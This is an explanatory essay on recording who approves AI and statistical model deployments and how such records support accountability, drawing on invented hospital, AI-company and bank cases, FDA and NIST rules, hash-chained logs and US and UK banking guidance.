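# Recording who approved AI deployment decisions and what it does for accountability

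## What an approval record is and what accountability needs from it

Organisations that release consequential systems, such as a bank's credit model, a heart monitor or a large AI model, often require a named person to approve the release and keep a written record of the approval. The record typically covers the evidence the approver saw, the objections colleagues raised and the decision itself. The usual justification is accountability, meaning that somebody has to answer for the release if the system does harm. How far a record can provide this depends on what accountability consists of, which an invented case helps to explain.

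A hospital group with five emergency departments buys an AI triage tool that uses arriving patients' symptoms and vital signs to rank how urgently they need a doctor. Four committees review it. The clinical committee notes the accuracy figures, the data protection committee has no objection, the IT committee confirms that the tool works with the hospitals' patient records, and the operations committee welcomes the shorter queues that the supplier forecasts. At the clinical meeting, an emergency physician points out that the supplier tested the tool on very few patients over eighty. The secretary writes down "a discussion took place". After the four approvals, the project manager switches the tool on at one hospital in March and at the other four in May. By July it has ranked eleven elderly patients with serious infections too low, and three of them have died. When the group's board asks who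 decided to release the tool, nobody can name the person, although every committee can show that it approved something.

### Decisions, sign-offs and records

The board is asking about a *deployment decision*, which is the choice to put a system into use, inside or outside the organisation, or to widen or change its use. By that definition the hospital group made two, and no committee considered the one in May. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the term mainly to releasing AI systems as models, applications or services, but it also discusses "internal deployment", where a developer keeps a system for its own staff. The definition here covers internal deployment because, according to the paper, the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions.

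A person with authority gives a *sign-off* by approving a decision and going on record as having done so. Noting some accuracy figures is not a sign-off. The *approval record* is the document or entry stating who approved what, when, on what evidence, over which objections and on what conditions. For the triage tool, a single page might have been enough, stating that the medical director approved its use at one hospital from 3 March after reading the supplier's test report, despite the objection about patients over eighty, and on condition that a nurse re-check every patient of that age. By signing, the medical director would also have accepted the residual risk, which is the danger that remains even with the nurses' checks. A *decision log* is the running, dated series of such records. The hospital's log would have had an entry for March but none for May. In this example the medical director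 is the *accountable executive*, the named senior person who must answer for a decision or an area of work, even if other people did the work and the testing.

Hospitals and AI developers keep other papers that an inquiry could mistake for an approval record. A system card describes a system's intended uses, test results and known limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have adopted such cards unevenly. An activity log records what a system did, for instance that at 02:14 on 9 April the triage tool put a woman of 84 in the second-lowest category of urgency. From the two together the board could learn that the tool had a weakness with elderly patients and that it misjudged this one, but not whether anyone with the power to stop the release had known of the weakness and thought the tool good enough anyway. That reasoning belongs in the approval record. Ziosi and colleagues point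 out that general risk management standards already include something close to it. Under these standards, organisations should record the results of a risk assessment and review them at the appropriate level, and in safety-critical fields the justification for going ahead often includes showing that the risk could not reasonably be reduced further.

### What accountability consists of

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The political scientist Mark Bovens recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to recover a narrow meaning for a term that has come to stand for almost anything good in government. He defines accountability as a social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct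 to a forum, the forum may ask questions and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks one of these elements is something else, such as publicity or consultation.

The actor can be a person or an organisation. An approval record contributes most directly to identifying the actor, because it gives the board a name without the board having to investigate.

The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. Keeping a record does not create a forum. If the hospital's board never reads the decision log, nobody is calling anyone to account, however well the staff keep it. An actor may also face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. After the deaths, a court would ask whether the medical director had met a legal duty, while a professional tribunal would ask whether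 a competent physician would have approved the tool. A record written for one may leave out what the other needs.

Accountability also requires a duty to explain and justify the decision. A statute or employment contract can impose this duty formally, but it can also be informal or self-imposed. An approval record cannot create the duty, but it can help someone fulfil it by preserving the reasons as they stood in March, before anyone knew about the deaths. Bovens adds that the explanation has to go to a particular forum. Transparency helps forums by giving them information, but it does not make anyone accountable by itself. The hospital group could publish every approval record on its website without any particular body examining them or the group having a duty to explain them to anyone.

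The board has to question people as well as read the record. It will want to know why a nurse's re-check seemed sufficient and how many nurses were on duty at night, and a page signed in March doesn't contain either answer. The page can still help the board decide what to ask. An entry such as "The physician objected that the supplier had tested few patients over eighty" gives it a specific question for the medical director, while "A discussion took place" gives it nothing to follow up.

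Judging an approval requires a standard from outside the record, which may come from law, professional norms or the hospital's own limits on acceptable risk. The record adds evidence of what the approver knew and what alternatives they had at the time.

Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The sanction need not follow, and it need not be formal or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, may have no power to punish and still be very effective in obtaining redress, and a public hearing can end a career. Bovens therefore writes "consequences" where others write "sanctions". If the board, regulators and courts all lack the power to discipline the medical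 director, a signed approval record does not give it to them.

Answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision, is only part of accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides accountability into three steps: answerability, debate and consequences. If a hospital's medical director must report to a board with no power to act, the hospital has answerability but lacks the rest.

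Answerability still has some value. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to explain oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse, as the basic form of responsibility. He also takes up an older complaint that philosophers of responsibility think too much about blame. People often ask "why did you do it?" because they want to understand. In the triage case, the project manager can explain that the tool was switched on because all four approvals had arrived, and the IT committee can explain why it thought the software would run. But the board wants to know why the group considered the danger to very old patients acceptable, and no one can give a reason because no one considered that danger.

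Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. It can still shape decisions in advance, because people who expect a hostile judgment may act differently. Whether recording approval affects risk-taking in this way is an empirical question.

### The problem of many hands

The hospital fails at the first step of Bovens's sequence, where the forum looks for the actor. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them.

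This problem arises quite reliably when committees have no named owner above them. In the hospital, each of the four committees answered a smaller question, such as whether the accuracy figures were sound or whether the software ran. None was asked to decide whether the hospital should use the tool on its own patients, given everything the four committees knew between them, and each could reasonably assume that another committee, or someone higher up, would decide that. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, draws on earlier work that sorts such failures into responsibilities that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Responsibility for releasing the triage tool was unassigned. If the clinical and IT committees each believed that they were checking the supplier's test data, and each checked less carefully because the other was doing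 so, responsibility for that check was duplicated.

The problem gets worse over time. Bovens observes that committee members inherit practices they did not choose and often leave before anyone can see how their own ideas worked out, so an organisation's conduct comes partly from "orphaned decisions". Software adds a further difficulty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) returns to four barriers that the philosopher and co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues warn that when software replaces people, accountability may disappear along with the people who used to bear it. Before March, for example, a triage nurse ranked the patients and could explain the ranking.

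Bovens describes four strategies for a forum facing the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account without identifying individuals. It can hold the chief executive to account for everyone. It can make any one member answer for all, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what that person contributed. Bovens considers this individual strategy the most morally adequate. It also depends most on good records, because the forum must reconstruct who did what.

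Thompson has long argued against holding only the organisation or its head responsible. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) he notes that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, at least in political organisations, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for others who were responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, so that everyone is equally guilty or everyone is excused. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame and used phrases such as "information was not shared" in its report. A reader who wanted to redesign the offices that had failed could not tell from the report which offices they were, and the hospital's minutes have the same defect.

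Thompson argues that individuals can be held responsible more often than people assume, if investigators describe the outcome narrowly enough. Perhaps no one person caused the deaths from the triage tool, but someone left the physician's objection unresolved. Failing to foresee a particular mistake also doesn't excuse an executive if such mistakes are common enough that any competent person would expect them. Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm in a large disaster exceeds the total blame that investigators can assign to individuals. The remedy is to designate overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor the organisation's structure and correct it, so that investigators will know whom to hold responsible next time.

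That is much of the case for an accountable executive, although Thompson is writing about oversight of whole organisations, not single releases. Thompson also argues that overseers need independence and information, and often a new office, so adding a line to an existing job description is not enough. The argument is conceptual. Thompson illustrates it with three public failures (the attacks of 2001, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis that began in 2007) but does not measure whether organisations with designated overseers fail less. The argument implies that writing the medical director's name on a form would help the hospital little if the director had no power to refuse the tool and never saw the supplier's test data.

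### Who caused it, whose job it was, who is to blame, who must pay

Even with a name on the form, the question "who was responsible?" is ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, reproduced in Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his ship's safety, for its loss and for the damages, each in a different sense. Hart also counted the mental capacity to control one's conduct as a separate sense. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) assume people have that capacity and use four senses: causal, role, moral and legal.

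Porter and colleagues count something as a cause of harm if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome, even if it was not the most important element. The supplier's thin test data meets this definition. The committees' approvals, the project manager's two switches, the nurse who followed the ranking, and the tool itself may also meet it. An approval record documents one decision in this chain, and clinicians and engineers need to use the activity log to find the rest.

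Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position. An assignment should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The project manager's assignment has such a conflict if the manager was ordered to launch on time and was also expected, without being told, to launch safely. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, so the hospital cannot assign the role to the tool. An approval record establishes role responsibility better than it does the other kinds, provided that someone assigned the role before the release.

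To be morally responsible for an outcome, a person must have caused it, been able to act otherwise, and been in a position to foresee it. To be blameworthy, they must also have fallen short of a duty or a decent standard of care. The chair of the clinical committee, who heard the objection and moved to the next item, seems open to blame, while a member of the IT committee who never heard it does not. The nurse had little real control, given a full waiting room and instructions to follow the ranking.

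Liability concerns who must pay. In common-law countries, a negligence claim needs a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty covers. But the law can also hold a party liable without fault. An employer can be liable for the wrongs of its staff, and *What's my role?* notes that this vicarious responsibility doesn't require the party that bears it to have contributed causally. Johnson explains that a supplier may owe compensation for a defective product even after doing everything possible to make it safe. The hospital group could thus compensate the families in full without its board knowing who had decided what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with liability, because the question of who compensates then displaces the other questions.

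Mixing the senses can also be unfair to the people nearest the accident. Porter and colleagues describe front-line staff as potential "liability sinks", who absorb legal consequences for failures further up. Their example is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty, but only the driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. The nurse in the triage case is in the same position. A record of the release would point the board to the people who accepted the tool's weakness months before the nurse encountered it.

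A signature can also attract misplaced blame. Cooper and colleagues observe that an accountable actor may not have directly caused the harm, but may have to answer for it because of their place in the hierarchy or their ability to explain it. An accountable executive is one example. Porter and colleagues treat a role as necessary for blame in a well-ordered system, but never sufficient. If the medical director had asked the right questions and received false answers because the supplier was concealing how few elderly patients it tested, the director would still owe the board a full explanation. The board might fairly conclude, however, that the fault lay with the supplier.

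## What a sign-off record contains and how it is kept reliable

If the medical director in the triage case had signed a form reading "triage tool approved", the hospital's board would have known little more than who approved it. To judge the approval, the board would also have needed to know which version the director approved, for which patients, and what the director had read beforehand. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, note that organisations often scatter such details across configuration files, tracking tools and emails. They propose keeping approvals in the same dated log as technical events. Each approval entry would name the decision's owner, give the reasons, state which model or deployment it covers and any limits, and link to supporting documents.

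### A completed record

The record below has those fields, plus others for objections, residual risk and expiry. It comes from an invented company, Tarnside, which is about to sell access to a language model called Tarn-4.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Tarn-4 to business customers over the internet |
| Version and configuration | Model build 4.0.2; system prompt 12; safety filter 7; tools: web search and code execution |
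| Permitted use | Drafting, coding and document analysis by up to 400 vetted companies. No access for the general public |
| Evidence | Test report 88, 3 November: with filter 7 on, the model gave usable help in 14 of 1,200 attempts to obtain hacking instructions. Tests covered English and Spanish only |
| Objection | Ruth Osei, head of adversarial testing, 9 November: "My team had four days with filter 7 instead of ten. We haven't tried attacks that last more than a day. Delay two weeks." |
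| Written reply | Marta Castellan, 11 November: "The same build had ten days of testing with filter 6, and filter 7 is stricter. I won't delay, but I am capping the release at 400 companies." Osei maintains her objection |
| Residual risk accepted | About 1 in 86 hacking requests may succeed. The success rate is unknown for longer attacks and for other languages |
| Conditions | Finish the six remaining days of testing (Osei, by 27 November). Review flagged accounts daily (Luis Brandt, from 13 November). Switch off code execution within 24 hours if any test shows a success rate above 3% (Brandt) |
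| Approver and authority | Marta Castellan, chief operating officer, who may refuse, delay or withdraw any release under section 4 of the release policy |
| Signature | Marta Castellan, 12 November 2026, 16:40 UTC: "I approve this release and accept the residual risk above" |
| Expiry | 12 February 2027, or on any change to the build, prompt, filter, tools or permitted users |

### What each field is for

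Suppose that in January an employee of one of Tarnside's customers uses Tarn-4 to break into a hospital's network. Investigators will want to know whether the system the employee used was the one Castellan approved. They can't tell from the name "Tarn-4", because engineers can change how the system behaves without changing the model. Engineers might loosen the safety filter, connect a new tool or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want organisations to version prompts, tools and safety policies, so that every change has an author and a date.

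The permitted use shows whether the harm happened within the limits of the approval. If the employee's company was among the 400, Castellan has to defend those limits. If a sales manager added a 401st company without asking, the manager has to explain that decision.

Investigators can learn from the evidence field what evidence Castellan had when she signed off. The field needs to identify the test report and its gaps, because someone who found only the words "safety testing complete" a year later could easily assume that Tarnside had tested the model in French.

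Investigators will also ask whether anyone warned Castellan and what she did about it. Her written reply gives reasons they can check. If filter 7 proves weaker than filter 6 against hacking requests, her argument for going ahead was wrong, and they can ask who told her the new filter was stricter. The note that Osei still objects also matters, because without it the reply could give the impression that the two had resolved their disagreement.

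An entry such as "risk: medium" would not show what risk Castellan accepted. Her actual entry gives a figure for the attacks Tarnside tested and states that the risk from other attacks is unknown. If the hospital break-in took three days of persistent attempts, she accepted the risk of such an attack without knowing how large it was, and she would have to justify that decision.

Conditions need an owner and a deadline because the approval depends on work not yet done. If the six days of testing never took place, investigators know to start with Osei. The authority recorded beside the approver's name shows whether that person could have refused. A 2026 proposal would assign a named person to every decision about a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time.

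The time of signing shows whether Castellan decided before the release and which facts were available to her. The expiry date shows whether her approval was still in force in January. Without an expiry date, four days of testing in November could be used years later to justify running Tarn-4.

### Signatures under 21 CFR Part 11

Makers of drugs and medical devices in the United States must keep many records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the federal regulation at 21 CFR Part 11, sets out when the FDA will treat an electronic record or signature as equivalent to one on paper.

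Part 11 requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Recording the meaning would have helped the hospital group, whose clinical committee "noted" the accuracy figures. The committee would have had to state whether it was reviewing the tool or approving it.

The rule also requires organisations to link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another. Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the organisation must verify, and nobody else may reuse it. Unless signers use biometrics, they need at least two forms of identification, such as a code and a password. The organisation must run the system so that misusing someone's signature would take at least two people working together.

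Part 11 requires computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails showing when people create, change or delete a record, and a change may not hide the earlier entry. If Castellan raised the cap from 400 companies to 500, both numbers would remain visible. The software must check that a person has authority to sign and, where appropriate, that steps happen in the permitted order. Organisations also need written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their signatures. According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying, although other FDA rules that require the records still apply.

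These controls make it hard for Castellan to deny that she signed. They are much less useful for judging whether she decided well, because Part 11 has no fields for evidence, objections or residual risk, and other rules determine what records must contain.

### Authorisation under the NIST framework

US federal agencies follow a more detailed procedure when they decide whether to run a computer system. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out seven steps. In the sixth, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether the security and privacy risk of running the system is acceptable. The official must consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency.

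The system's owner assembles a package for the authorising official. It contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, a summary, and a "plan of action and milestones" for fixing the remaining weaknesses. If assessors test again after a fix, they add the new findings and leave the original results unchanged. The official consults the agency's senior risk manager and then authorises the system or refuses. If the official refuses, the system cannot go into operation, or must stop if it is already running. Only the official can accept the risk, and the official may not delegate that decision.

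The decision document sets out the conditions, any events that should trigger a review, and either an end date or a schedule for renewing the authorisation. After signing, the official must keep checking that the owner follows the conditions, and can rescind the authorisation if not. NIST also addresses the orphaned decisions that Bovens describes. A new authorising official reviews the documents and, if the risk seems acceptable, signs a new or updated decision, taking responsibility for the system.

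The framework covers expansions like the hospital group's move to four more sites in May. For identical copies of a system, one official can authorise the common version, but an official at each site must still accept the risk of using it there. NIST also lets several officials authorise a system jointly, and the authorisation lapses if they stop agreeing. Joint authorisation seems to bring back some of the problem of many hands.

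NIST wrote the framework for security and privacy, so it does not directly address whether a language model gives dangerous answers. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

A disputed case at the Social Security Administration shows why a signed acceptance of risk needs the other fields too. In June 2025, according to NPR (2025), the agency's cybersecurity staff assessed a plan to copy its central database of Social Security records to a cloud environment. They wrote that unauthorised access would be "catastrophic" and recommended against using real data. In July the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, issued a provisional authorisation in which he accepted "all risks" and wrote, "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk". The agency denies doing anything improper. Its commissioner, Bisignano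 (2025), told the Senate Finance Committee that it had followed the NIST framework and its usual process, and had found no unauthorised access to the data.

The quoted sentence identifies who accepted the risk, but it does not describe the risk or address the staff's recommendation. News accounts also differ on the official's role. FedScoop, summarising a whistleblower's complaint, says Moghaddassi requested the authorisation, while NPR says Moghaddassi granted it. Separate fields for the requester and the approver would show who did each.

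### Detecting changes to the log

All of these fields lose their value if someone can rewrite them after an accident. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a digest. In a hash chain, the log's software calculates each entry's digest from the entry's own text joined to the previous digest:

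*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its digest, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues start their chain with the word "GENESIS".

Suppose Tarnside's log has three entries, with invented four-character digests in place of real ones:

| Entry | Text | Digest calculated from | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
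| 1 | Staff may use Tarn-4 internally | GENESIS and entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Release to 400 companies; Osei maintains her objection | 7c1e and entry 2 | b20f |
| 3 | Extend release to 2,000 companies | b20f and entry 3 | 44da |

After the break-in, someone edits entry 2 to read "Osei withdraws her objection". An auditor who recalculates the digests gets 91a3 for entry 2, where the log has b20f. If the forger also replaces b20f with 91a3, entry 3's digest, 44da, no longer matches, because Tarnside calculated it from b20f.

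The method takes little processing time. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured tens of microseconds per entry for one such system. The system also caught every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials, as expected from the mathematics.

But a forger who controls the whole log can also recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. A forger can also delete the latest entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. This works only if the auditors have the latest digest and the number of entries from a source outside the company's control.

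Tarnside could send both to its outside auditor every Friday without revealing its records, because nobody can work back from a digest to the text. It could also publish the digest somewhere many people would hold a lasting copy. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) gives the weekend edition of the New York Times as an example. The company does not need a public blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording public input into AI systems, treats a signed internal log as sufficient, with periodic deposits at an outside service where appropriate.

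Tarnside then depends on the auditor. *AIREP* (2026) warns that a dishonest witness could sign two conflicting versions of the log and show each to a different person. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defence in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone relies on it.

Adding witnesses does not make an entry true. If Castellan writes that testing lasted ten days when it lasted four, the chain will preserve the false statement. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that a hash chain cannot recover events that nobody recorded. If Osei raised her objection in a corridor and nobody wrote it down, the log will still pass every check.

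### How records break

The simplest failure is signing late. Suppose Tarnside releases the model on 13 November and Castellan signs on the 20th, after a week without complaints. Her record looks like a judgment about the evidence of 12 November, but she signed it knowing how the first week had gone. A digest lodged with an outsider would stop her from back-dating the record, but not from writing it late. To prevent late signing, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations could require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment. The release software could enforce this by keeping a model switched off until there is a matching approval.

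A model can also change after approval. In December, Tarnside's engineers replace filter 7 with filter 8 because customers complain that Tarn-4 refuses harmless requests. This ends Castellan's approval under its own terms, but the model keeps running unless someone notices. Software can catch the mismatch by comparing the approved configuration with the one in use. Deciding which changes need a new signature is harder. NIST calls a change significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy, and leaves each organisation to set detailed criteria. With a language model, one new sentence in the system prompt might be significant. Tarnside avoids this judgment by ending the approval after any change, but that could send Castellan so many requests that she stops reading them.

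Conditions go unmet when nobody has the job of checking them. Osei's team might move to the next model, miss the 27 November deadline, and never run the last six days of testing. The record would help investigators discover this in January, but it would not have prevented it. Castellan could put a reminder in her calendar, or Tarnside could make the approval lapse automatically when a deadline passes without proof that the owner has met the condition. The automatic lapse is stronger because the release stops if people forget the condition, whereas with a reminder it would continue.

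A record can be accurate in every other field and still name someone who had no real choice. If Tarnside's chief executive has already announced the launch date and would overrule or replace Castellan for refusing, the chief executive made the decision. Part 11's authority checks would not reveal this, because they establish whether people are allowed to sign, not whether they could refuse. The decision log gives some indication of whether approvers can refuse. If it contains 200 approvals and no refusals, delays or reductions in scope, a board should ask what happened the last time an approver wanted to refuse, although the proposals may all have been excellent.

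Having one person sign off one release works poorly for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or changing files. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, more than any manager can approve one by one, so organisations can instead give a standing approval for a class of actions. *Mandato* (2026) proposes that a person digitally sign a mandate stating what an agent may do. Every entry in the agent's activity log then records the exact mandate and version in force and the outcome of each check. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar guidance, under which each entry names the agent and the person who authorised it, and the software writes the entry as the action happens.

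If a Tarnside agent deletes a customer's files, investigators could use such a log to find the mandate that allowed the deletion and the person who signed it. They would not need to recalculate the whole log, even if it were enormous. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes how to arrange the digests in a tree, so that about twenty of them are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million. The signer would have to answer for allowing deletions in general, without having known about this one, so the wording of the mandate is very important. A signer can defend "may delete temporary files older than 30 days" much more easily than "may manage storage".

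Frequent updates raise a similar difficulty. NIST allows "ongoing authorisation", in which continuous monitoring replaces the fixed end date. An agency can use it only after a full initial review, and the authorising official must still review the results on a schedule and accept the risk again. Some makers of medical AI can likewise get specified future changes approved in advance. Tarnside might let its engineers alter the system prompt whenever the new version passes a fixed set of tests, and send everything else to Castellan. Thirty small changes could each pass those tests and together make the model behave quite differently from when she reviewed it. Tarnside would therefore have to compare each new version with the last one Castellan examined in full, not only with the one before it.

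## Independent challenge before approval of models in banks

When Osei objected to the release of Tarn-4, the executive she was trying to persuade could overrule her. Banks try to give critics of their statistical models a stronger position. They use these models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and to estimate how much they might lose on trades. In most large banks, someone who did not build a model has to test it before a manager approves it.

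### One credit model from start to finish

Suppose a bank called Marrable wants a model to estimate how likely each car loan applicant is to default within a year. It plans to make 10,000 loans of $20,000 and expects to lose half of each loan that defaults. If the model puts the average chance of default at 2%, Marrable will set its interest rates to cover 200 defaults, or $2 million. If the true figure is 3.5%, it will lose $3.5 million.

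Bankers call this danger *model risk*. According to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), it has two main causes: a model may contain errors, or people may misuse it or misunderstand its limits. For example, Marrable could lose money by using an accurate car-loan model to price loans to small businesses.

Priya Nair, the developer, builds the model from loans made between 2015 and 2021. She documents its purpose, data, assumptions and tests, and signs an attestation that the documentation is complete and that she ran the tests it describes. Joel Whitcombe, who runs car lending, signs as the model's owner. His signature means that he wants the model for the stated purpose and will keep to any limits on its use.

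The file then goes to Hanna Lindqvist, a validator in another department, whose pay does not depend on how many car loans Marrable makes. She rebuilds the model and runs it on loans from 2022 and 2023, which Nair did not use. The model predicted that 1.8% of borrowers with an employer would default, and 1.9% did. For the 900 self-employed borrowers, it predicted 2.6%, or about 23 defaults, but Lindqvist counts 47. Nair replies that 900 loans is a small sample. Lindqvist calculates that, if the model were right, chance would rarely move the count by more than ten, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. She suspects that the model learned from years of low interest rates, when self-employed people found it easier to keep up their payments.

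Lindqvist signs a validation report recommending that Marrable use the model only for applicants with an employer. Samuel Oduya, the head of model risk, makes the decision. Whitcombe tells him that a fifth of his customers are self-employed and that he needs the whole model by June. Oduya approves the model for applicants with an employer, requires loan officers to assess the others by hand, and gives Nair until December to rebuild the weak part. By signing, he accepts the residual risk.

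Marrable enters the model in its *inventory*, a list of all models in use, under development or recently retired. The entry gives the version, the people responsible, the approved use, the unfinished work and the date of the next review. Each quarter Whitcombe signs a report comparing predicted with actual defaults. If defaults exceed the prediction by more than 25%, he must tell Oduya within five days. Lindqvist must test the model on motorcycle loans before Whitcombe can use it for them.

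Banks divide these signatures differently, and some leave the approval to a committee. US supervisors have focused on whether someone in Lindqvist's position can change the outcome, and have not prescribed who signs.

### What US supervisors asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the 2011 guidance. Bankers know it as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which the agencies defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence.

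Each of these could fail separately at Marrable. If Lindqvist's bonus rose with car lending, she would have a reason not to look closely at the self-employed borrowers. If she could not rebuild the model, she would have to take Nair's word for how it worked. And if Oduya habitually approved models regardless of Lindqvist's findings, even an accurate report would have no effect. The Federal Reserve therefore told banks to judge their validation partly by what they did about the problems it uncovered. Developers and users could do some of the testing, provided that an independent party critically reviewed it and did further work.

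The agencies also expected the board and senior management to set the bank's overall approach to model risk, and board members to make sure the level of risk stayed within their tolerance. When validators lacked the data to test a model properly, senior managers were to be told of its limitations in full and to make sure the bank compensated for them, for instance by restricting the model's use. Internal auditors were to assess whether the whole arrangement worked. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and what its weaknesses were.

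In the guidance attached to their letter, the agencies accepted that control staff might let a bank use a model temporarily before finishing the normal validation. They wanted other controls on that power, such as a timetable for completing the validation and limits on the model's use in the meantime. They also suggested that the inventory list any exceptions to policy and the names of the people responsible for developing and validating each model. A bank that followed this advice would have had something close to a decision log.

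### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Banks should bring their policies into line with "supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards; supervisors will not criticise a bank for non-compliance |
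| Board | Members should keep model risk within their tolerance | No explicit expectation of the board |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as a timetable | Possible where, for example, the business need is urgent, with warnings and controls |
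| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The agencies kept effective challenge, which they now describe as the work of experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. They still consider it sound practice for a bank to specify which individuals are responsible for key activities "from development through validation and ongoing monitoring". Marrable would therefore still name Nair, Lindqvist and Whitcombe. The passage does not expressly mention the person who approves the model, although a bank could reasonably count approval as a key activity.

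The loss of supervisory criticism could matter more to Lindqvist than any change in the definitions. The 2011 guidance was not law either, but when Whitcombe pressed for an early approval, Lindqvist could warn Oduya that a bank examiner might object. That warning carries less weight under the new guidance, though the Federal Reserve notes that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner would have to show that Marrable's lending was unsafe, not just that nobody had validated the model.

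The agencies justify the change by citing fifteen years of experience and the need to match effort to risk. They have a reasonable case, since a yearly review of a minor model can take a validator away from one on which billions of dollars depend. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also notes that the OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation. But the agencies made the guidance unenforceable for all models, when they could have exempted minor ones and kept firmer expectations for important ones.

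Under the provision on urgent use, a bank that uses a model before validation is complete should consider the model's limitations more carefully, inform the people affected and choose controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The agencies no longer suggest a timetable for finishing the validation and do not specify who should approve the early use. At Marrable, Whitcombe's June deadline might count as an urgent business need. If it did, the bank could start lending to the self-employed with Lindqvist's work half done, and only its own policy would determine when she had to finish.

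The only AI models the guidance excludes are generative and agentic ones. It would still apply if Nair built her default model with a neural network, but not if she used a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend whom to reject. The agencies say generative and agentic AI is new and changing quickly, so they leave each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments from banks and the public but imposes no duties.

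### A named senior manager in Britain

British supervisors have moved in the other direction. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the country's banks, published its own principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA expects the board to approve the bank's approach to model risk and receive regular reports on it.

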